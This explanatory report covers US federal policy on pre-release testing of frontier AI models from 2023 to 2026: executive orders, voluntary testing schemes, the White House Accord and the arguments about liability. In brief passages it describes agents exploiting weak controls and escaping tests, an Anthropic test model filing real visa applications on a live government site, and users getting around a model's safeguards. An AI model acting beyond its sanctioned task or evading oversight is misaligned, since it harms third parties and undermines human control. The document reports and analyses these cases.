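# How US federal deregulation affects the testing of AI models before release and accountability for the harm they cause

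## Pre-release testing and the federal rules on it, 2023 to 2026

Pre-release testing is the testing that a developer does, or lets others do, before offering an AI model to customers, to learn whether the model can or will do serious harm. The developer is the company that trains the model and decides on its release. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and a few others test their frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, in this way. The US government has never required them to run these tests, but from October 2023 to January 2025 it required them to report some of the results. President Donald Trump ended that requirement on his first day back in office, and federal oversight has since rested on agreements, invitations and pledges. These multiplied in 2026, once models had become good at breaking into computers.

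Developers spend money and time on testing, and more of both if the result is bad. The effect of withdrawing federal requirements therefore depends on what has replaced them and on how much they had added to developers' own reasons for testing.

### What a test looks for

A dangerous failure is a capability or behaviour of a model that could cause serious harm if nobody found or fixed it. Examples include giving useful help with a biological weapon and tending to enter computer systems without permission.

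In a capability test, the developer gives the model tasks of known difficulty and counts how many it completes. To test for computer attacks, a tester might give the model a program with a hidden flaw and ask it to find the flaw and write code to exploit it. Testers can't follow a model's advice through to a finished biological weapon, so they ask it questions that a laboratory specialist would find hard. Developers often switch off the model's safeguards for these tests to learn what it could do for someone who bypassed them. A high score is strong evidence that the model has the capability, but a low score may only mean that the testers gave it poor instructions or too little time.

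In adversarial testing, which the field calls red-teaming, people try to make the finished product misbehave with its safeguards in place. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023) defined red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system, usually by dedicated teams that adopt an attacker's methods. What a team finds depends a good deal on its skill and how much time it has.

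Agents, which are models that work through many steps by themselves with tools such as a browser or a command line, need a different kind of test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, gave the Associated Press the example of an agent booking a flight (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety*, 2026). Older methods checked only whether the agent had booked the right flight. An agent can pass that check despite making a serious mistake along the way, which a tester can find only by reading every step. Kapoor said there is still no standard process for doing this.

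Testing an agent can also cause harm itself, since an agent with real tools may get out of the test. In October 2026 the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for developers who train and test agents. The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains their central term, "control incident", as a case where an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits on its task or human oversight of it. The agencies exclude actions that an outsider tricked the agent into taking, because they treat those as instructed. They advise developers to expect that agents will often find and exploit badly configured controls, and to assess the risk before a test run begins.

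A developer that gets a bad test result can respond in several ways. It can retrain the model to make the behaviour rarer, or add safeguards such as filters that block certain requests. It can restrict access, as Anthropic did with its model Mythos, which in June 2026 was open only to what Fortune (2026) described as a small group of trusted partners, including big technology companies and banks. It can also delay the release until it has a remedy, or cancel it. Each of these steps reduces the developer's revenue or gives competitors more time, and a developer doesn't have to take any of them for a failure that no one tested for.

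### Three kinds of legal pressure

Law can affect that choice in three ways. A testing duty requires a developer to test a model before release or let someone else test it. A reporting duty requires the developer to tell a government or the public about test results or incidents. A consequence is what the developer faces when a failure causes harm or the developer breaks a duty: damages, a fine, a court or agency order, or the loss of a market.

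A developer that has a duty to report its tests but no duty to run them can test as little as it likes, as long as it reports truthfully. If it must test but not report, it can keep alarming results private. A developer can still face consequences where neither duty exists, because a person injured by a product can sue whether or not any rule required tests. Most of the federal instruments of 2026 are requests, and a duty with no consequence for breaching it is close to a request.

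### What Executive Order 14110 required

An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can give them power over private companies only by drawing on powers that Congress has already granted, and a later president can cancel it with a signature. Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, drew on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence.

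Under Section 4.2, the Secretary of Commerce had to require continuing reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". The White House defined such a model by its ability to perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The examples were making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons more accessible to non-experts, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model with such capabilities counted even if it had safeguards.

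The reports had to describe the training and how the company protected it against sophisticated intruders. They also had to state who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that anyone needs to run the model) and how the company guarded them. Finally, they had to give the results of red-team tests and describe what the company had done in response.

A definition by capability is hard to apply before anyone has tested the model, so the order used the amount of computation in training as a stand-in. Until Commerce set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic). The threshold was a thousand times lower, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if their machines were in one data centre, connected by fast links, and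 could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at full theoretical speed, would take about twelve days to reach 10^26 operations.

Section 4.2 required companies to report test results but did not itself require them to run tests. Companies were to report results from tests that followed NIST guidance, which the order gave NIST 270 days to write. Until the guidance existed, a company had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four dangers: biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influence on real or virtual events, and self-replication. A company that had run no such tests had no test results to report.

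The order also did not give anyone the power to block a release. If a company had reported that its model could guide a novice through making a nerve agent, the Commerce Department could have contacted the company but could not have used the order to stop the launch. Wilfully refusing to report carried a modest penalty under the Defense Production Act, a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

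The Commerce Department meant to turn the demand into a standing rule. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, proposed requiring developers to report every quarter. The bureau had not issued a final rule when Biden left office, and the revocation then removed the order that the proposal was based on.

### The withdrawal of 2025

Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025. Three days later, the White House gave its reasons in the fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), saying that Biden's order had put "onerous and unnecessary government control" on the development of AI and would stifle private innovation. This overstates the effect of section 4.2, since a duty to send in reports controls very little, but it fits other parts of the order better. Biden had also told agencies to move towards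 making safety guidelines mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure, and had asked the Department of Homeland Security to recommend rules on the training and release of models that might help with weapons. These provisions gave some support to the view that the reports were a first step towards licensing.

A further order, issued on 23 January, required Trump's advisers to review immediately all policies, regulations and other actions that agencies had taken under the revoked order (*Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, Benton Institute copy). Agencies then had to revise or rescind any that stood in the way of American leadership.

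The AI Action Plan of July 2025 made this a general programme, with three pillars covering innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes the plan as a call to examine and remove onerous regulations. But the plan also assigned a Commerce Department office to evaluate frontier models for national-security risks, in partnership with their developers.

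That office began in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within NIST. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), but it continued to test models by agreement with developers. The federal government therefore removed less in 2025 than either side's rhetoric suggests. It ended one reporting duty, along with the prospect of a rule to make that duty permanent, but there had been no testing duty to remove.

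Still, the loss of the reporting duty is easy to underrate. A legal duty to report test results gives people inside a company a reason to test properly and record what they find, and it gives the government information about models that developers have not volunteered. After the duty ended, the government saw only what developers were willing to share.

### CAISI's agreements and the May draft

In May 2026 CAISI made new agreements with developers to test their models. These agreements are voluntary, so a developer that declines breaks no federal rule. In return, developers get a kind of tester that the market does not supply. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, has argued that private testing organisations lack the capacity and the security clearances to replace government reviews, as MeriTalk reported in *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

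CAISI was poorly equipped for this role. Its budget is $10 million a year, according to the Associated Press, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In April 2026 it got a new director, who lost the job within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. The office also stopped publishing its reports on how models performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why. By November its staff were reporting informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or bury its findings, while others expect that closeness to the president will bring it attention and money.

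On 22 May 2026 Politico published a draft White House executive order under which the government would see the most capable models up to 90 days before their developers shared them with others. According to Craig McDonogh, the founder of a consultancy, in PPC Land (2026), Trump had been due to sign the order that month but postponed it after objections from industry and from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported that Sacks's objection surprised White House staff who had thought he supported the order.

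The order Trump signed on 2 June differed from the draft in two notable ways, according to the lobbying firm BGR in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). It shortened the window from 90 days to 30, though some in industry had wanted 14. It also added the Secretary of Commerce, whose department houses CAISI, to the officials whom the lead agencies must consult.

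### Executive Order 14409

The Federal Register published *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) on 5 June as Executive Order 14409. Most of the order concerns the defence of computer networks. It sets 30-day deadlines for agencies to harden federal systems, and directs the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to form a clearinghouse with industry to find and patch software flaws. Section 3, on frontier models, gives the agencies 60 days to set up a procedure.

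The procedure, as the White House's text of *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* lays it out, runs like this:

- A developer with a model in training may ask the government whether it is a "covered frontier model".
- The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials, by means of a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities".
- If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
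- The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get early access so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure.

The 30 days run before the release to partners, which may come well before the public can use the model. If officials find during those 30 days that a model can take down a power grid, they may share their assessment with the developer, but the order sets out no further step. Under Section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

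This order covers fewer dangers than Biden's. The benchmark measures only cyber capability, whereas Order 14110 also named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the evasion of human control. A model that made a pathogen easier to build but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. CAISI may still examine such a model under its agreements if the developer consents.

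On another point, the newer order is better designed. Biden's stand-in threshold measured computing power, so a developer that learned to train more efficiently could reach the same capability without crossing it. A threshold based on tested capability avoids that problem. But the new threshold is secret, so a developer has to ask the NSA whether its model has crossed it. Under Biden's order, a developer could calculate before training started whether a model would exceed the published limit of 10^26 operations.

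In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan (Iris) Liu makes a related complaint, that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch an error. She proposes that federally funded research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory assess the models. They have secure facilities and staff with security clearances, and take no money from the developers. She also wants NIST to publish criteria for who counts as a trusted partner, because none exist at present. She concedes that an extra assessor would add time and expense, but thinks this is manageable. Her proposals would make the government's verdict more reliable but would not give it legal effect.

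The order does mention criminal penalties in section 4, which directs the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. The section is evidently aimed at criminals who use AI models. The courts will have to decide how far existing law applies to a developer whose own AI agent breaks into a computer.

### A framework that nobody outside has read

The 60 days ran out on 1 August. A White House official told Semafor that the agencies had met the deadline, but on the morning of the first briefing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details. An official had already confirmed to reporters that the framework was final, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Wang (2026) noted in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that the White House had not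 disclosed the document, the test metrics or the date companies would start using it. On 10 September the White House had still not published the framework, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

The day before, 28 organisations had written to Trump asking him to make the framework public. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), whose signatories ranged from Public Citizen and Demand Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the free-market right. They accepted that national security might justify withholding some portions, but argued that the public should know the standards and structure of a process that could lead to a model being withheld from the public. They also argued that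 sharing the document only with the largest companies would favour those companies over smaller and open-source developers.

The complaint about competition also bears directly on testing.

A developer that has never seen the criteria cannot run the same tests itself beforehand. Semafor pointed out that a company without a briefing would face a complicated choice about whether to opt in.

### How a voluntary scheme pressed on releases

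Section 3(c) rules out a permit, so any influence the government had on releases in the summer of 2026 had to work by other means, some of which the order provided. Officials help choose the trusted partners, who are a developer's first customers for its best model. Section 2 also directs CISA to help federal agencies, states, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered frontier models where appropriate. A developer that denied the NSA access to its models would risk losing business from these customers.

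Other developers' support for the order added to the pressure. Fortune reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed it on the day Trump signed it, so a later refusal by any one of them would have stood out. The White House had also considered a window three times as long in the draft it abandoned, and a developer that turned down 30 days would have given supporters of compulsory review an argument for it.

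The practice also began before it was formally set out. Semafor reported in August that officials expected the framework to mirror evaluations of advanced models that were already under way. Anthropic had limited Mythos to selected partners before the order existed, and it added another 150 organisations on the day of the signing. By midsummer, releasing a model first to the government, then to partners and finally to the public was therefore a familiar sequence, and the order gave it official standing.

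Outsiders can't easily judge how often this changed a release date or a safeguard, because the benchmark, the framework and the talks were confidential. The Mythos case is weak evidence of federal influence, since Anthropic's restriction came before the order. Given the incentives, I think informal pressure works best on large companies that sell to the federal government and expect to keep doing so.

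It gives small or defiant developers much less reason to cooperate, and it lasts only as long as the officials applying it stay interested.

### The White House Accord

By late September the administration had shifted its emphasis to what Trump called "self-policing". On 29 September he and six executives signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* lists the executives: Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia.

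Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and make sure the models do not enter technical systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that this monitoring works, and so will an independent external auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board of directors will receive the reports and make sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

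The Accord covers a wider range of dangers than Order 14409, which is a real gain. But the outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls work as the company intends, so a developer with weak controls could pass if they work as designed. Business Standard noted in *US AI accord* that the Accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify one method of testing. The reports go to the company's own board, and the Accord contains no promise to send them to the government or the public.

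The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The signatories acknowledged that it might make sense "over time" to write the steps into law. Biden also obtained voluntary safety commitments from a similar group of companies, in July and September 2023, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). The firm also sees an antitrust risk in the companies' plan to meet regularly and set standards, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow development.

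The Accord had no timetable until officials met the signatories on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates from the White House statement. The companies agreed to do three things by 31 December 2026: form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for putting the controls in place. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the board committees "will aim" to meet by then. None of these deadlines had arrived in early December, so compliance could not yet be measured.

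### The Super Intelligence Force and a change of vocabulary

The Accord's title reflects a change in official terminology. On the day of the signing, Trump also ordered the executive branch to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", to the extent that the law permits. In federal documents since then, "SI" usually just means AI, not a system more intelligent than people. Older documents keep their wording. Crowell & Moring cite a poll in which 53% of respondents preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% the new term. The order also called for a proposed legal definition within 60 days. If Congress adopted it, the definition could matter more than the name, because definitions determine which companies a statute covers. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, its second new name since it was the AI Safety Institute.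 In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask what has happened to the center's mission through these changes.

On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Its leaders are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which has its own investigation of developers; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the federal personnel office. The force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force's report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due on 1 February 2027, 120 days after the announcement.

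The choice of leaders suggests a focus on security. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that the administration was framing model safety as a national-security matter for executive discretion and secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be its contact point with the Force. According to the National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, the department's task force will coordinate prosecutions and lawsuits and develop guidance on how to judge companies' compliance measures. Neither the Force nor the department's task force has placed a duty on developers.

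Congress may yet do so. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses from January, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes work on a revised FRONTIER Act, a bill with reporting and audit requirements. On 10 November, Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced a separate bill that would make the NSA's review compulsory. Some states already have binding laws. At the federal level, the position in early December 2026 was as follows.

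| Instrument | What it required | Of whom | Binding? | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110, section 4.2 (October 2023) | Reports on training, security of weights, red-team results and large clusters | Developers above 10^26 operations (10^23 for mainly biological data); owners of large clusters | Yes, through the Defense Production Act | Up to $10,000 or a year in prison for wilful refusal | Revoked on 20 January 2025 |
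| Commerce's proposed reporting rule (September 2024) | Quarterly reports on the same matters | Developers and cluster owners above set thresholds | Would have been | As above | Not final when Trump revoked the order beneath it |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Review and removal of burdensome rules; evaluation of models with developers' consent | Federal agencies | No duty on developers | None | Current policy |
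| CAISI agreements (May 2026) | Access to models for government tests | Developers that sign | By consent only | None for declining | Office now named CAISSI, without a permanent head |
| Draft order (May 2026) | Government access for up to 90 days | Developers of covered models | Never took effect | None | Abandoned |
| Executive Order 14409, section 3 (June 2026) | Classified cyber benchmark; access for up to 30 days before release to partners | Agencies must run the scheme; developers may join | Not on developers | None | In force |
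| Framework under Order 14409 (August 2026) | Details undisclosed | Developers that opt in | No | None | Final in August; still unpublished on 10 September |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, internal team, external auditor, board committee | Six signatory companies | No | None | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Super Intelligence Force (October 2026) | Report on risks and opportunities within 120 days | Federal officials | No duty on developers | None | Report due on 1 February 2027 |
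| NIST, NSA and CISA practices for agents (October 2026) | Ten practices for preventing and handling control incidents | Organisations that train or test agents | No | None | Current guidance |

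## The case for fewer federal requirements

Opponents of federal requirements agree that a developer should not need the government's permission to release a model. They disagree about the voluntary testing that the Trump administration arranged in 2026, and several would accept a narrow federal law.

The administration argues mainly that fewer requirements promote growth and national strength. In his June order, Trump took credit for "slashing the bureaucratic constraints" that Biden had placed on developers, as Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted. Some officials have been more open to requirements. In the spring of 2026, Kevin Hassett, who directs the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order that would make developers show that advanced systems were "proven safe" before release, much as drug companies must satisfy the Food and Drug Administration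 (FDA). Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, then said that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Daniel Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, saw the episode as a sign that a permission system turns technical decisions into political ones.

Andrew Ferguson chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer-protection law. He prefers to act on evidence of harm rather than write rules in advance. Ferguson (2025), in *Prepared Remarks of Chairman Andrew N. Ferguson*, told a competition forum in Seoul that he was a "cop on the beat", not a central planner. Most of the speech concerned competition law, but he urged his audience to take the same approach to AI.

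The analysts split over voluntary testing. Castro, of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, wants Congress to give CAISI more money to test models in partnership with developers. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute calls the same arrangements "a licensing system in disguise" in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (2026). He wants Congress to replace them with a statute that covers only significant risks and limits what regulators can do. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a piece in the newsletter Out of Control apparently by Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, also calls for a statute, with clear standards and civilians in charge. Many in this camp would like that statute to preempt, or displace, state law. Jennifer Huddleston of Cato fears that a patchwork of state rules could disrupt innovation, according to Broadband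 Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026).

### Developers have their own reasons to test

A developer whose model fails in public loses customers and damages its reputation with those who stay, so it will test the model without being required to. Because the developer also knows the model better than any official does, a testing requirement mostly adds paperwork.

People who oppose requirements tend to assume that voluntary testing works well enough, rather than argue for it. Castro comes closest to making the argument, observing that most major developers already took part in voluntary testing and had generally not objected to government access. Carvao (2026) reported in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that its work with Anthropic and OpenAI uncovered vulnerabilities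 that the companies later patched.

But customers punish only the failures they notice and care about. Between May and August 2026, an Anthropic model under test filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. The company had meant it to fill in a practice form, which had failed to load. The applications were a nuisance to a government department, not to a customer who could switch to another company. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure" in ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026).

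Defenders of the voluntary approach can answer that Anthropic reported the visa episode itself, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, and that the department processed none of the applications. Developers' motives for cooperating pose a harder problem for these defenders. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight* predicts that developers will join the government's scheme "if only to forestall more invasive regulation later". If so, voluntary testing works partly because compulsory testing remains possible, and it would weaken if Congress permanently ruled out compulsory testing.

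### Tests written into law go out of date

Models change within months, while agencies take years to write and revise rules. A test written into law will soon measure the wrong thing, and developers will still have to pay for it. Ferguson told lawmakers that by the time heavy-handed regulators understand AI, "it will have changed", according to The Record's *FTC's Ferguson tells lawmakers agency won't regulate AI until after problems occur*. Castro contrasts the pace of model development with the five to nine years aviation officials spend reviewing the safety of new aircraft. A Lawfare contributor says laws without an expiry date tend to outlive their purpose, and cites California's AI safety law, SB 53, as an example.

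The American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* argues that an official certificate of safety would offer "at most a false sense of security", because even developers with full access to their own models can't eliminate false answers. That is a good reason not to issue certificates but a weaker reason not to test, because a test can find one dangerous failure without proving that there are no others.

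Legislators can also require testing but leave the method to a technical agency, require the agency to revise it every year, and put an expiry date on the whole law. Another article in Just Security treats cyber capability as measurable enough to support a legal threshold, and criticizes Trump's June order mainly for being voluntary.

In Londoño's account of the summer of 2026, however, the government left the standard to officials, and afterwards nobody outside the government knew what had made certain models too dangerous to release or what would make them safe enough. Detailed rules go out of date quickly, while flexible ones give officials discretion that they can abuse. A published standard, revised regularly enough to keep up with the models, would reduce both problems.

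### Fixed costs favour the largest companies

Some compliance costs hardly vary with a company's size. A developer needs lawyers, auditors and documents whether it has fifty employees or five thousand, so these costs take up a larger share of a small company's budget. Rules therefore protect large companies from smaller rivals, which gives large companies a reason to ask for rules.

In Seoul, Ferguson called regulation "a potent weapon wielded by incumbent firms" and cited the economist George Stigler, who set out this theory in 1971. He returned to the theory in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in AI development and a narrow antitrust waiver so that rivals could discuss safety. Without naming Anthropic, Ferguson said that companies asking for both rules and an exemption wanted "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency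 from challenge", The Indian Express reported in *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, made a similar complaint. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of using fear to win rules that would suit it.

A suspect motive does not make a rule bad, however, and a law can exempt small companies. In the autumn Anthropic gave members of Congress a draft bill that would require developers to test, report and submit to outside evaluation. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the framework behind it, which would exempt start-ups by covering only developers that train very large models and have either annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research budget above $1 billion. Ferguson himself sees little sign of entrenched incumbents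 so far. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August he called competition among model developers "pretty ferocious" and said the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling.

In the Seoul speech, Ferguson argued that such proposals look sensible but are often carefully crafted to protect monopolies. An exemption also ends when a company grows past the threshold, so it may not last for fast-growing challengers, which are the companies most likely to threaten the leaders.

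How much this matters depends on how large the costs are, and neither Castro nor Londoño gives a figure. Ferguson told senators in April 2026 that the FTC's preliminary analysis of a Biden-era rulemaking on AI and algorithmic pricing had pointed to "staggering" compliance costs. *FTC Oversight Hearing*, an account by the lawyers VanDruff and Cahill (2026), includes no sum or method. The rulemaking also concerned prices, so even a careful estimate would reveal little about the cost of pre-release testing.

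As a rough comparison, CAISI runs on $10 million a year. If compliance cost one developer that much, it would take 1% of the research budget of a company at the $1 billion threshold in Anthropic's framework, or 2% of the AI revenue of one at the $500 million threshold, but half the budget of a start-up that spends $20 million a year. The true burden could be higher, because these figures leave out delay and the staff time that developers give to CAISI's tests. Even so, the argument looks much stronger against duties on every developer than against duties on the largest few.

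### Delay has its own cost

While a useful model waits for approval, the public can't use it. The Lawfare contributor argues that this loss compounds because new ideas build on earlier ones, so a delay now also slows later progress. Foreign developers keep working during a US review, so the United States could lose its lead while dangerous capabilities are still developed abroad.

The second half of this argument has strongly influenced the White House. Trump said he had delayed his order in May because he didn't want to threaten the US lead over China, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Jay Clayton, head of the Super Intelligence Force, treats the lead as a safety measure because the country that leads can better address the dangers. "The risk of not being first is high," he said in remarks that appear in Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton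 As AI Czar* (2026). Castro adds that people could still download foreign open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. In June, an analysis for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) predicted that Chinese systems with fewer guardrails would probably match Anthropic's newest public model within months.

The strength of the argument depends on how long a review takes. Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, wants reviews to finish within "a few days or a few weeks", Carvao reports. A developer can keep training its next model while officials test the finished one, so a review of that length delays sales more than research. China has also required security assessments and registration for many public-facing generative AI services since 2023, though largely to control content. If rivals are only months behind, the operators of power grids and hospitals have a greater need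 for early warning. CFR notes that there may be little time to build defences against new models.

Castro doubts that officials would act quickly, and has warned that innovation would "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". Events in the summer of 2026 give his view some support. Customers lost access to one Anthropic model for more than two weeks, and OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model, reportedly at the White House's request. But officials had no statutory deadline in either case, so these delays are poor evidence of how a review with a fixed time limit would work.

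### Existing law already punishes harm

Fraud, computer intrusion and the sale of defective products are unlawful whether or not AI is involved. If courts and agencies enforce those laws, developers will pay for the harm they cause and take care to avoid it, so new duties are unnecessary. Castro compares AI models to publications. The law punishes defamation and fraud after publication but does not make authors seek approval first. Clayton applied the same principle to AI products that hack websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026): "If your product does that, you are responsible." Ferguson has opened an investigation of several leading developers for unfair or deceptive practices, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

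The FTC has limited means of making anyone pay, though. The Supreme Court has ruled that the agency cannot win money for victims under section 13(b) of its statute. Mark Meador, Ferguson's fellow commissioner, told the senators in April about a case over intimate images in which the agency stopped the conduct but could not obtain millions of dollars for victims. Ferguson also says the agency no longer pursues AI tools merely because someone might use them illegally, and concentrates on false claims. A developer that openly admitted it had not tested for a danger would not be making a false claim.

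Ferguson concedes that enforcement after the fact "will not catch every competition problem", but prefers it to the "costly dragnet effect" of rules. That tradeoff is easier to accept when the harm is an overcharge, which a court can order a company to refund, than when it is an attack that shuts down a hospital.

The administration then weakened its own argument. In October the Super Intelligence Force warned developers of unspecified consequences if they failed to report and fix security incidents. In November its officials advised agencies to limit liability for these incidents for 12 months to encourage companies to report them, according to *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, a summary of a Bloomberg report in the Egyptian newspaper Shorouk News. Limiting penalties in exchange for information may be sensible, but a government that suspends penalties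 can't also cite them as a reason not to require testing.

Some opponents of regulation also want less liability. Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *Where We Are Headed (Part II)* notes that American law has largely shielded railways, electricity suppliers and internet companies from lawsuits over their customers' misuse, and argues for similar protection for AI developers. The essay would still hold a developer liable if its model escaped during an internal test and began to scam people.

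### Officials could punish companies they dislike

Trump's June order gives officials a say in choosing early-access partners. Londoño said this could "open the door to potential weaponization" against companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

In February 2026 Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The company had refused to loosen contract terms that barred the use of its models for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, as R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts. The Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. It had never applied that label to an American company. Anthropic sued, and a court blocked the sanctions with a preliminary injunction. EFF, a digital-rights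 group that filed a brief in the case, called the sanctions "clear retaliation". The case was still going on in June.

The Commerce Department then used a different power, telling Anthropic by letter on 12 June that it needed a licence to supply its new models Mythos 5 and Fable 5 abroad, or to any foreign national inside the United States, including its own staff. Anthropic saw no way to comply except to switch the models off for everyone. The department acted because Amazon researchers had found that users could get around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The Cato Institute pointed out that other developers had models with advanced cyber capabilities and apparently received no such letter. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised the reversal as part of a volatile policy.

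Castro argues that the Pentagon dispute would have gone very differently if officials could easily have held up all of Anthropic's releases. That is plausible, but the Pentagon used its power over suppliers and the Commerce Department used export controls. They would still have those powers if Congress never required testing. A statute might even limit how they use them. Under Anthropic's draft bill, only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Londoño partly agrees, since he thinks even an FDA-style process would offer public reasons and a right of appeal. The Anthropic cases therefore support legal limits on officials more than they support leaving developers without duties.

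### Which duties the arguments count against

All six arguments count against a testing requirement, especially one that makes release depend on official approval. They are weaker against a reporting requirement, and their implications for liability vary.

| Argument | Reporting duty | Liability for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Developers have their own reasons to test | Counts in favour: customers can't react to failures they never hear about | Counts against it weakly |
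| Written tests go out of date | Little force: a developer can report whatever tests it chose | No force |
| Fixed costs favour large companies | Some force, since reports also need staff and lawyers | Some force, since lawsuits and insurance are costly too |
| Delay has its own cost | Little force if reports may follow release | Some force if fear of lawsuits slows releases |
| Existing law punishes harm | Little force: enforcers need the information | Counts in favour |
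| Officials could punish companies | Some force if officials can pick whom to pursue over reports | Less force, because courts decide |

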